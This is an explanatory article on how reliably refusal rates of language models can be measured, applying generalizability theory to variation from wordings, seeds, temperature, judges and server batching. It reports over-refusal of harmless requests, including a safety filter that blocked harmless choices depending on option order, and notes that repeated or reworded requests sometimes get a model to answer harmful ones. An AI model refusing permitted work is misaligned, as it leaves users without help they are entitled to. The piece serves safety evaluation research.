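# How reliable is a language model's refusal as a measurement

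## Refusal as a score with error in it

A refusal is an answer in which a language model declines a user's request. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, such as help with building a weapon, and to answer the rest. To test this training, an evaluator sends the model a list of harmful requests, records whether it refuses each one, and reports the share refused, called the refusal rate. The same procedure measures over-refusal, the refusal of requests that deserve an answer, when the list contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?"

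A refusal rate depends partly on the model and partly on how it was measured, though readers tend to treat it as a fact about the model alone. Someone chose the wording of every request, the text around it, the settings under which the model wrote its answer, and the method for deciding what counts as a refusal. Other reasonable choices might have given a different rate. A refusal rate is therefore like an exam mark, a score with some error in it. Educational testers have long worked with such scores, and their tools apply to refusals with little change.

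### How a refusal evaluation runs

Measuring refusal starts with a set of requests, usually a small one. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the common sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Research groups often cut them further, to 159, 100, 50 or even 40, typically to save computing time.

Software then wraps each request in a template, which is fixed text that includes markers for where the user's turn begins and ends, often a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see), and sometimes a persona or an instruction about the form of the answer. The model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. The software either takes the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).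 In sampling, a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn, and a number called the random seed determines the result of each draw. Finally, a judge, which can be a person, a rule or a second model, reads the answer and labels it. A refusal scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the mean of the scores is the refusal rate.

Most benchmarks have run each request only once, largely because they use greedy decoding. Beyer and colleagues call it the dominant setup in robustness research and describe it as convenient and deterministic. The same prompt should give the same answer, so a second run seems redundant. But deployed chatbots usually sample their answers, so a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still produce harmful answers in a significant share of real conversations. One greedy answer per request cannot measure that share. *The Instability of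 Safety* (2025) studies this problem directly by varying seeds and temperature.

There is a reasonable case for asking a model each question only once. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats run-to-run noise as usually minimal for items scored right or wrong and more of a problem for open-ended writing. Refusal has features of both, since the label is binary but the judge reads free text. Greedy decoding, at best, removes only the sampling randomness, so the score still depends on the wording, template and judge that the researcher happened to choose.

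Ordinary error bars, which papers in this field rarely give, do not cover those choices either. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 positive results on 150 prompts give a standard 95% confidence interval of 0.417 to 0.583. That interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were chosen, and they add that the true uncertainty is probably much higher. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a measurement pipeline for auditing generative AI, reports that several of the researcher's choices change a safety rate even when the system under test stays the same, and that rerunning a fixed specification also gives a different rate.

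### One error term or several

Classical test theory, the older of two ways to handle such error, treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. This definition is useful, but E combines all sources of error. An evaluator who learns that a refusal score has a reliability of 0.6 knows that the score is poor, but not whether to use more paraphrases, more runs or a better judge.

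Treating all error as one quantity also produces wrong forecasts. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, describes a hypothetical writing test in which everyone answers three essay prompts and the same two raters mark every essay. Its reliability is 0.74. The classical Spearman–Brown formula assumes that all error shrinks equally as the test gets longer, so it forecasts that doubling the number of prompts will raise reliability to 0.85. The correct figure is 0.82, because part of the error comes from raters favouring different writers, and extra essays don't reduce that part. Similarly, adding paraphrases to a refusal test doesn't reduce the error that comes from relying on one idiosyncratic judge.

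Generalizability theory splits measurement error into its separate sources. A measurement may vary with the ruler, the person who writes down the reading, or even the lighting. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam gave the theory its full form in a 1972 monograph, and Brennan (2001) wrote the textbook that most later work relies on. The theory has its own terms, and most disputes about refusal scores turn out to be about one of them.

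The *object of measurement* is whatever the score should describe, which for now is one request put to one model. A *facet* is a set of similar conditions under which somebody could have taken the measurement. Wordings form one facet, seeds another and judges a third. An object's *universe score* is the average score it would get over all the conditions the evaluator declares acceptable. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes Cronbach and colleagues' description of it as "something like the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". If a refusal scores 1 and any other response scores 0, a universe score of 0.75 means that the model refuses the request in three-quarters of the acceptable ways of asking.

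In a *crossed* design, the evaluator measures every object at every level of the facet, for example by writing every request in the same four styles, such as formal, casual, terse and slangy. In a *nested* design, each object has its own levels. This happens whenever someone writes four new paraphrases for each request, because the second paraphrase of one request doesn't correspond to the second paraphrase of another.

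A facet is *random* if its levels stand for a larger set, and *fixed* if they are the only ones of interest. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) used both kinds in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, a study of language models as essay markers. They treated the raters (two people and seven models) and the individual writing tasks as random, and the two types of task, story and email, as fixed, because every future version of the exam would contain both. Their language models were part of the measuring instrument, whereas a refusal evaluation measures the model itself, often with a second model as the judge.

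In Brennan's writing test, treating the essay prompts as fixed rather than random raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 on the same data, only because the tester no longer claims that the scores would hold up with other prompts. A company whose product always runs under one system prompt can fairly treat that template as fixed, but a researcher who wants to know how the model behaves in other people's products cannot.

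All this assumes that someone can say what the acceptable conditions are. *ASSERT* reports how far a rate moves across specifications instead of estimating variance components, and reserves generalizability theory for cases where an evaluator can specify a defensible universe of conditions. That caution is fair, because nobody has a list of all the ways to ask for something, let alone a random sample from it. Brennan holds that the investigator chooses the universe, and that other people need to read its definition closely because the universe may be of little use for their own purposes. Defining the universe openly seems enough to keep the calculation from being misleading, though four hand-picked styles are still not a random sample.

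For refusals, a perturbation is a change to the prompt or the run that should leave the right decision unchanged. If a model refuses a question in slang but answers it in formal English, the difference is error. If it answers only after the user gives a legitimate reason for asking, the difference may be good judgment, and counting it as error would penalise the model for that judgment.

### The one-facet model

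Take requests (r) crossed with styles (s), with one answer for each combination. The model for a single score is

X(rs) = μ + ν(r) + ν(s) + ν(rs)

Here μ is the overall mean, and ν(r) is how much more or less than average the model refuses request r. The style effect ν(s) is how much style s raises or lowers refusals across all requests, and ν(rs) is the remainder. The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

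σ²(X) = σ²(r) + σ²(s) + σ²(rs)

Each term on the right is a *variance component*. A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the components. A decision study, or D study, uses them to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has run.

The remainder combines the interaction between request and style with the noise of that particular run. An interaction occurs when, for example, slang gets one request answered but makes no difference to another. If the model refuses a given request in a given style with probability P, the noise in a single answer has variance P(1 − P), which is largest at P = 0.5 and is zero when the model always or never refuses. Stanford AIMS Lab derives this for 0/1 scores and concludes that only repeated answers to the identical prompt can separate noise from interaction. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses 14,400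 essay scores but still has to treat the highest-order interaction and pure error as one residual, because it has only one score per combination of conditions.

To estimate the components, the evaluator computes a mean square for each source. For requests, this is the sum of squared distances between each request's mean and the overall mean, multiplied by the number of styles and divided by the number of requests minus one. The mean square for styles swaps the two roles. The residual mean square takes whatever squared variation is left and divides it by (requests − 1) × (styles − 1). NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides, gives the estimators, here with n(r) requests and n(s) styles:

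σ²(r) = [MS(r) − MS(rs)] / n(s)

σ²(s) = [MS(s) − MS(rs)] / n(r)

σ²(rs) = MS(rs)

The subtraction corrects for residual variation, which would make the requests' means differ somewhat even if the model treated all requests alike. In small samples the result can be negative, and analysts by convention set it to zero.

Two coefficients follow for a design that averages each request over n styles. The generalizability coefficient is

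Eρ² = σ²(r) / [σ²(r) + σ²(rs)/n]

and the dependability coefficient is

Φ = σ²(r) / [σ²(r) + σ²(s)/n + σ²(rs)/n]

Eρ² and Φ differ only in whether the style component counts as error. Suppose that slang lowers the chance of refusal by the same amount for every request. An evaluator who tests everything in slang will still rank the requests correctly from most to least refused. But every estimated refusal rate will be too low, and a statement such as "the model refuses this request at least nine times in ten" will be wrong for some requests. Eρ² is therefore the right coefficient for a ranking, because it leaves the common shift out of the error, and Φ is the right one for an absolute claim, because it includes the shift. Φ can never exceed Eρ². The two are equal in a nested design, where requests have different wordings and so have no common shift.

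The formula behind a published coefficient is a safer guide than its name. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab uses "generalizability coefficient" for a ratio with the item variance in the denominator, but the standard term for that ratio is Φ for a single observation.

### Four requests in four styles

An evaluator gives a model four requests in the same four styles and scores each refusal as 1.

| | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 | Style 4 | Mean |
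|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Request B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Request C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Request D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Each of the sixteen scores lies 0.5 from the overall mean, so the total sum of squares is 16 × 0.25 = 4. The squared distances of the request means from 0.5 add up to 0.625, which multiplied by the four styles gives 2.5. The squared distances of the style means add up to 0.125, which multiplied by the four requests gives 0.5. The remaining 1.0 is the residual.

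| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2.5 | 3 | 0.833 | (0.833 − 0.111) / 4 = 0.181 |
| Styles | 0.5 | 3 | 0.167 | (0.167 − 0.111) / 4 = 0.014 |
| Residual | 1.0 | 9 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

With one style, Φ is 0.181 / (0.181 + 0.014 + 0.111) = 0.59. With four styles, both error terms are divided by four, and Φ is 0.181 / (0.181 + 0.031) = 0.85. The same calculation gives Φ for other numbers of styles. The last column below is the standard error of a single request's score, which is the square root of the absolute error variance.

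| Styles per request | Eρ² | Φ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.13 |

Three styles are enough to reach a Φ of 0.80, and seven to reach 0.90. Increasing the number of styles from one to three raises Φ far more than increasing it from three to seven.

The style component is small even though style 1 draws refusals three times as often as style 4. With only four requests, residual variation alone can make the style means differ considerably, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the spread between them here. Most of the error comes from style affecting different requests differently.

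Shavelson and Webb call estimated variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory because estimates from samples of ordinary size are unstable. The request component of 0.181 has a standard error of about 0.17 under their general formula for sampling variance. This figure is rough, since the formula suits normally distributed scores better than zeros and ones. Sixteen answers are enough to illustrate the method but not to judge a real model.

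Both coefficients also depend on how much the requests differ from one another. If the model instead refused in fifteen of the sixteen cells, all three mean squares would be 0.0625, and the request component and Φ would both be zero. Yet the standard error with four styles would be 0.125, smaller than before. Φ would be low because there would be no differences between requests for the evaluation to detect. Many harmful-request benchmarks must be close to this situation when the model is well trained, so a coefficient reported without its standard error can badly mislead.

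Suppose that every answer in the table came through the same template. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". When the data contain only one level of a facet over which the evaluator wants to generalize, the interaction between that facet and the object of measurement is counted in the object's own variance component. The 0.181 for requests would then be partly real differences between requests and partly differences in how they react to that one template. If the split were even, the Φ of 0.85 for four styles would really be 0.43 at best. Ten separate studies, each with a single template of its own, would all overstate the coefficient in the same way, and averaging them would not remove the overstatement. A side study, possibly a small one, that puts the same requests through at least two templates would help.

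### Three questions, three designs

In the worked example, the evaluator wants to know whether the model refuses a particular request, so the object of measurement is the request and the coefficient is Φ. Asking the same request in more ways makes its score more precise. Adding requests to the benchmark improves the estimates of the variance components but not the precision of any one request's score. Request B, refused in three styles out of four, has a standard error of 0.18, so its universe score could plausibly lie between about 0.4 and 1. For the most dangerous requests, an average may also be the wrong target. If a universe score of 0.75 means that one acceptable phrasing in four gets an answer, a user who wants the answer only needs to rephrase the request a few times.

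When the question is whether model A refuses more than model B, the object of measurement is a whole model, and the requests become a facet. Differences between requests, which were the signal before, no longer help. The best design is fully crossed, so both models get the same requests in the same styles through the same template, and the same judge labels the answers. Anything that shifts both models' refusal rates equally then cancels, and the remaining error comes from interactions, such as slang or medical topics raising one model's refusal rate more than the other's. Eρ² is therefore the right coefficient. An evaluator who takes A's rate from A's developer and B's from B's developer loses the cancellation, because each developer's wording, template and judge affect only one model's rate.

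The number of models limits what such a study can establish. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models, treating four benchmarks and four scaffolds (software that runs a model through extra prompts or steps) as random facets. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking of the models could be anywhere from worthless to very good.

Is a model's refusal rate above a pass mark? There is no ranking in this question, and differences between requests matter only because the benchmark samples them. What counts is the standard error of the overall rate, since an evaluator cannot say on which side of a line the rate falls without it. For N requests in n styles, the variance of the rate is

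σ²(r)/N + σ²(s)/n + σ²(rs)/(N × n)

The middle term does not contain N, so with the components from the worked example, the standard error is 0.12 for 1,000 requests in a single style and still 0.12 for 10,000. The usual binomial standard error for 1,000 requests at a rate of 50% is 0.016, which would understate the uncertainty more than sevenfold. Writing each of 250 requests in four styles also requires 1,000 answers but lowers the standard error to 0.07.

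*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) extends this kind of projection to items, prompt variants and repeated runs together. It also notes that language models are in one way easier to study than examinees, because every extra item, variant or repeat just takes more calls to a model. The evaluator can therefore trade one against another within a single budget, whereas a tester of people has to ration raters and occasions. The paper recommends running a small pilot across the conditions that vary in actual use, then spending the budget on the sources of variance found in the pilot.

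## Asking the same question again with a new seed or temperature

The easiest pilot is to send a model the same request several times. Because the wording and template stay fixed, any change in the label must come from the sampling, the computation or the judge.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. At temperature T, the probability of token i is proportional to

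exp(z(i) / T)

Suppose a model at temperature 1 starts its reply to a borderline request with either "I'm sorry", with probability 0.9, or "Sure", with probability 0.1. The odds of a refusal are 9 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T, so they become 81 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 3 to 1 at T = 2. A new seed can change which opening a particular run gets, but it doesn't make the model more or less likely to refuse.

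One token sampled early can determine the whole answer, because every later token depends on the ones before it. Refusals tend to open in a few stock ways. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) looked at 91 harmful requests that the open model Qwen 2.5 7B refuses under greedy decoding, and 87 of the refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of the sampled answers to greedily refused requests diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those answers didn't match any known refusal opening, and the rest refused in other words.

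### 876 requests, twenty runs each

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen gave four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times without a system prompt, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

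The flip rate is the share of requests whose label changes at least once across repeated runs. The first four rate columns below each cover five runs, and the next covers all 20.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 runs | Mean stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 0.944 |
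| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 0.938 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 0.938 |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. But full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%, and Larsen suspects that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone.

A flip rate means little without the number of runs. If a model answers a request 5% of the time and refuses it otherwise, the label will change at least once in 23% of five-run tests and 64% of twenty-run tests. Part of the increase in the twenty-run column therefore comes from having more chances to see a flip.

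Larsen's Safety Stability Index, in the last column, is less sensitive to a single odd answer. For each request it is the share of runs that received the most common label:

SSI = (runs with the most common label) / (all runs)

One copyright request drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index, the share of the most common response type, is 11/20 = 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. Depending on the model, between 6.7% and 12.0% of requests were unstable. The average index across models fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1, a small but statistically very clear drop.

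The index also depends on the number of runs. If a model gave one of two labels at random with equal probability, its index would average 0.69 over five runs and 0.59 over 20, because one label usually comes up more often by chance. The index is not a reliability coefficient, because it ignores how much the requests differ. A model that refused all 876 requests every time would have a perfect index of 1, but its reliability would be undefined.

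### Copyright requests and partial answers

Instability varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword after the fact, and the 112 copyright requests had a mean index of 0.568, with nearly nine in ten unstable. Hacking requests averaged 0.862 and misinformation requests 0.822, while the 15 self-harm requests averaged 0.990 with none unstable. Larsen attributes the copyright result to the models having no clear line for whether reproducing protected text is harmful. The copyright requests raised the overall flip rates reported above, so those rates may not be typical of other topics, such as weapons.

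How the judge's three labels become a score matters about as much. The average flip rate over the four models is 24.9% with all three labels, 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The 17.8% figure applies when a refusal scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Counting partial help as refusal removes more than half of the original flips, so many of them were changes in how much the model hedged, but one request in nine still flipped.

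### Identical answers with different labels

The seed should make no difference under greedy decoding, yet between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests flipped at temperature 0. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text under all five seeds for 643 of the 876 requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 154.

A model's answers can vary between runs even with greedy decoding, probably because of rounding. The order in which a chip adds numbers can change with the other requests it is processing, and the resulting tiny difference can determine which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, found that only 12% to 58% of answers repeated exactly across runs with greedy decoding, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the labels flipped.

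Larsen could isolate the judge's effect by looking at requests where the model gave five identical answers, since any difference in their labels must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of Llama's 643 sets of identical answers and to 9 of Qwen 2.5's 154. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. If it were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would cause about 51 flips. This estimate is rough, since answers that repeat exactly may be easier or harder to label than the others. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so its labels were sampled too, and an evaluator could remove some of this noise by lowering that setting.

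### Are three runs enough?

Larsen recommends one run per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when pooling across temperatures. He bases this on tests of Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as judge. For each request, he drew a random subset of its 20 runs and checked whether the subset's majority label matched the majority label of all 20, which he calls the ground truth.

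| Runs drawn | Agreement with the majority of all 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 100% |

Larsen says that the last row is 100% by construction, but the same problem affects the rows above it, because the drawn runs are part of the ground truth they are checked against. His fixed-temperature test uses five seeds as the ground truth. If the model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a request, the majority of three of those seeds will match the majority of all five 81% of the time, while three fresh seeds would match it half the time. He also finds that temperatures of 0.7 and above need all five seeds for more than 97% agreement, but this is partly an artefact, because five seeds always agree with themselves.

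The percentages also look high because most requests got the same label every time. With this judge, 68% of the requests never changed label in 20 runs, so any single run was bound to agree with the majority. On the other 32%, one run is wrong about 23% of the time and the majority of three about 15%. A majority label also hides how often a model answers a dangerous request, which may be what a safety evaluator cares about most. If the model answers in eight of 20 runs, the majority label is still "refusal", and a smaller sample with the same majority label counts as correct.

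A G study of the same data would avoid the circularity. It would take each model separately and score refusals as 1 and everything else as 0. Requests (r) and temperatures (t) are crossed, since every request met all four temperatures. Runs are nested within each combination, because a seed has no common effect across requests. The variance of a single score then splits into four parts:

σ²(X) = σ²(r) + σ²(t) + σ²(rt) + σ²(run)

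The temperature component measures the shift shared by all requests, and σ²(rt) measures how much requests differ in their reaction to temperature. The last component contains sampling, rounding and judge noise. Five runs per combination are enough to separate this noise from σ²(rt), which was impossible with one run. An evaluator who treats temperature as fixed can compute Φ at a single setting.

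Larsen's figures allow a rough estimate of that Φ for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1. When one of a request's five labels differs from the rest, the estimated run variance is 0.2, and when two differ it is 0.3. The flip rate of 23.6% and the mean index of 0.926 at this temperature fit a mix of these two cases, with an average run variance of about 0.06 over all requests. With a refusal rate of 79%, a single score has a total variance of about 0.16, which leaves 0.10 for differences between requests.

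| Runs per request, T = 1.0 | Approximate Φ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.90 |

At temperature 0, the same steps give about 0.92 for a single run. All of these estimates are probably too low, because they count a change from partial to full compliance as noise, which would not change a refusal score. So Larsen's advice to use three runs is about right for this model if the aim is a Φ of 0.80, although his agreement figures don't support it well. The advice addresses only the noise between runs, and Brennan's "problem of one" still applies, because each request had a single wording and template.

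### What a clean record can rule out

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows a method from electronics, where engineers stress a part repeatedly to find out how often it fails. Broadwater sent 90 requests, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark, to four models 100 times each at temperature 0, and also ran 50 repeats at temperature 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

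He reports detailed temperature-0 failure rates for two of the models, under three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse under each definition, but the ratio between the models ranges from 2.5 to 11.4 depending on which definition is used. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures under the broadest definition are gibberish. Its overall failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates barely changed.

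Broadwater's main argument is that shallow testing hides these differences. With three runs per request, Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B scored almost the same (0.978 and 0.989, where 1 is perfectly safe). Under Broadwater's own scoring rules, the 100-run labels give about 0.88 and 0.92. The number of runs can't explain this drop, because an average over three runs has the same expected value as an average over 100. Something else probably differed between the two phases, perhaps the labelling. More runs do help identify which individual requests fail some of the time, and how often.

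For that question the arithmetic is simple. If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives too high an upper bound when n is very small.

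| Calls, all refused | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A model that refuses a request three times out of three may still answer it more often than not. Even after 100 refusals out of 100, the failure rate, meaning how often the model answers, could still be nearly 3%, or about 3,000 failures in 100,000 calls. At 3% per call, a user who tries 20 times has a 46% chance of getting at least one answer. In Larsen's study, 454 of the 3,504 pairs of request and model produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. The median expected number of tries for those 454 pairs was two, but this figure excludes every pair that never complied.

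Broadwater warns that independence is only an approximation and that real uncertainty may be larger. *RefusalBench*, a biology benchmark (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), sent 19 models 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, repeating each request five times at temperature 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100% for their refusal rate. The rule of three, which assumes independent trials, gives a similar limit, a failure rate of at most 4%.

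But these are 15 requests, each repeated five times. If repeats of a request always gave the same result, 75 answers would tell an evaluator no more than 15, and the upper bound for requests of this kind would be 18%. In between, with m repeats per request and a correlation ρ between them, the effective number of calls is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.6, close to the single-run Φ estimated for Llama above, the 75 calls are equivalent to about 22 independent ones, and the bound rises to 13%. The correlation may be close to 1 for the four Claude models among the seven. Their refusals came from a content filter outside the model, and a filter that uses only the request as input would presumably return the same result every time. The evaluators would have learned more from testing additional requests than from repeating the same ones.

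### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. Sampling can change the outcome through either the trace or the answer that follows it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) separated these two effects by generating five traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, then five answers from each trace. A judge scored every answer from 0, a refusal, to 1, full and specific compliance. They compared the spread of all 25 scores for a request with the spread of the five scores from the same trace.

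| Model | Average standard deviation, all answers to a request | Average standard deviation, answers from one trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halves the spread in the two DeepSeek models and nearly eliminates it in GPT-OSS-20B. The halving is weaker evidence than it looks, because small groups of scores often show no spread when the unusual outcome is rare. If a model complied 5% of the time regardless of the trace, the average standard deviation would drop from about 0.18 over 25 answers to 0.09 over five. This artefact can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, where the spread fell by a factor of 15. Estimating separate variance components for traces and for answers within traces would remove the artefact from the other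 comparisons.

The evidence is clearer for individual requests. For one request about identity theft, the DeepSeek Llama model's five traces led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all answers from the same trace got the same score. Yamaguchi and colleagues then took the opening sentences of those traces, made the model continue from each one, and scored 15 answers per opening. Two of the openings were nearly paraphrases of each other, but the answers averaged 0.00 after the one that described someone asking for the information and 0.98 after the one in which the model tried to work out how a person might commit the crime.

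An evaluator of a reasoning model should generate a new reasoning trace for every repeat. If the trace completely determines the outcome, 25 answers from five traces contain only five independent results, rather than the 25 they would contain if each answer had its own trace.

### The models of 2026

Larsen's models were small, and he left open whether larger ones would be more consistent. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) includes some relevant data from screening requests for a persuasion experiment. In August 2026, Jordan collected the benign and merely controversial requests that each of six models had refused once, then gave them to that model four more times at its default settings. He counted a request as changeable if it drew at least one refusal and at least one non-refusal. A label counted only if two judges from other companies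 agreed on it.

| Model | Refused requests with mixed results in four more runs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 1.9% |

Frontier models still change their answers, some much more than others. Jordan's rates are mostly lower than Larsen's at temperature 1, but the two studies are hard to compare. Jordan used fewer runs and discarded labels on which the judges disagreed, which probably removed many borderline answers. His requests were also ones a model should arguably answer, so he measured the stability of over-refusal more than that of safety.

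In *RefusalBench*, the Claude models were far steadier than that. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different results in only 6 of 703 matched runs at temperature 0.7. Run-to-run noise in either model would have made their results differ more often, so there can't have been much of it. Weidener and colleagues think a filter with a few standard refusals produced this pattern. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that the models themselves are stable.

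Newer open models do not always refuse more consistently than older ones. Howard and colleagues tested seven newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three Gemma 4 models, on 2,650 requests with ten seeds. When a model refused a request under greedy decoding, it also refused in 91.9% of samples on average at temperature 2, which is far above most default settings. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest rate on one of the three benchmarks, 84.0%, compared with 92.1% for the much older Llama 3.1 8B.

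In ten samples per request, 14.5% to 38.2% of the requests refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. If every request had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in each sample, about 57% would lose it at least once. Part of the difference comes from incoherent answers, which count as lost refusals in the 8.1% but are excluded from the 14.5% to 38.2%. The rest suggests that the failures are concentrated on certain requests, as they were in Larsen's study.

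Tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, give similar results. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) repeated each test several times and counted it as failed if any run ended in an unsafe action. More repeats exposed more failures in every model, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding runs can never lower such a count, so the informative result is how fast it rose. Many of the vulnerable tests failed within the first few runs.

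Repeating a request can also give a precise refusal rate that may apply only to that exact prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble, and excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because the model's safety filter blocked so many of these harmless choices. In one task, the filter blocked 89% of calls that listed the gamble first and 1% of calls that listed the sure option first. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none. A thousand repeats of only one order would have given a narrow error bar around either 89% or 1%, without showing that the order mattered.

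## The same prompt on a differently loaded server

The rounding differences that probably changed Larsen's answers at temperature 0 depend on how many other requests the server is handling at the time.

A GPU, the chip that runs most language models, has to read the model's weights from memory for every token. Reading them once for many requests saves time, so servers process requests together in batches. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) found that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on a laptop GPU answered 1.8 prompts per second one at a time and 47.5 per second in batches of 32, with each answer taking only 23% longer. Large services mostly use continuous batching, which DigitalOcean explains lets a waiting request join the batch as soon as another one finishes. The batch can therefore change in the middle of an answer, and users can't control it.

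### How batch size changes a token

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum post, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

On the left, rounding removes the 0.1 before the subtraction. A language model computes a token's score by adding up thousands of products, and the GPU splits each long sum into parts. The software may split the sum differently for a different batch size, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. The additions then happen in another order, which slightly changes the score.

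The same prompt can produce different outputs because the batch size changes with the load on the server. Many engineers used to attribute this to the chip, whose parallel parts can finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rejected that explanation in a 2025 analysis quoted by Willison (2025), because a typical pass through a model contains hardly any operations that depend on which part finishes first.

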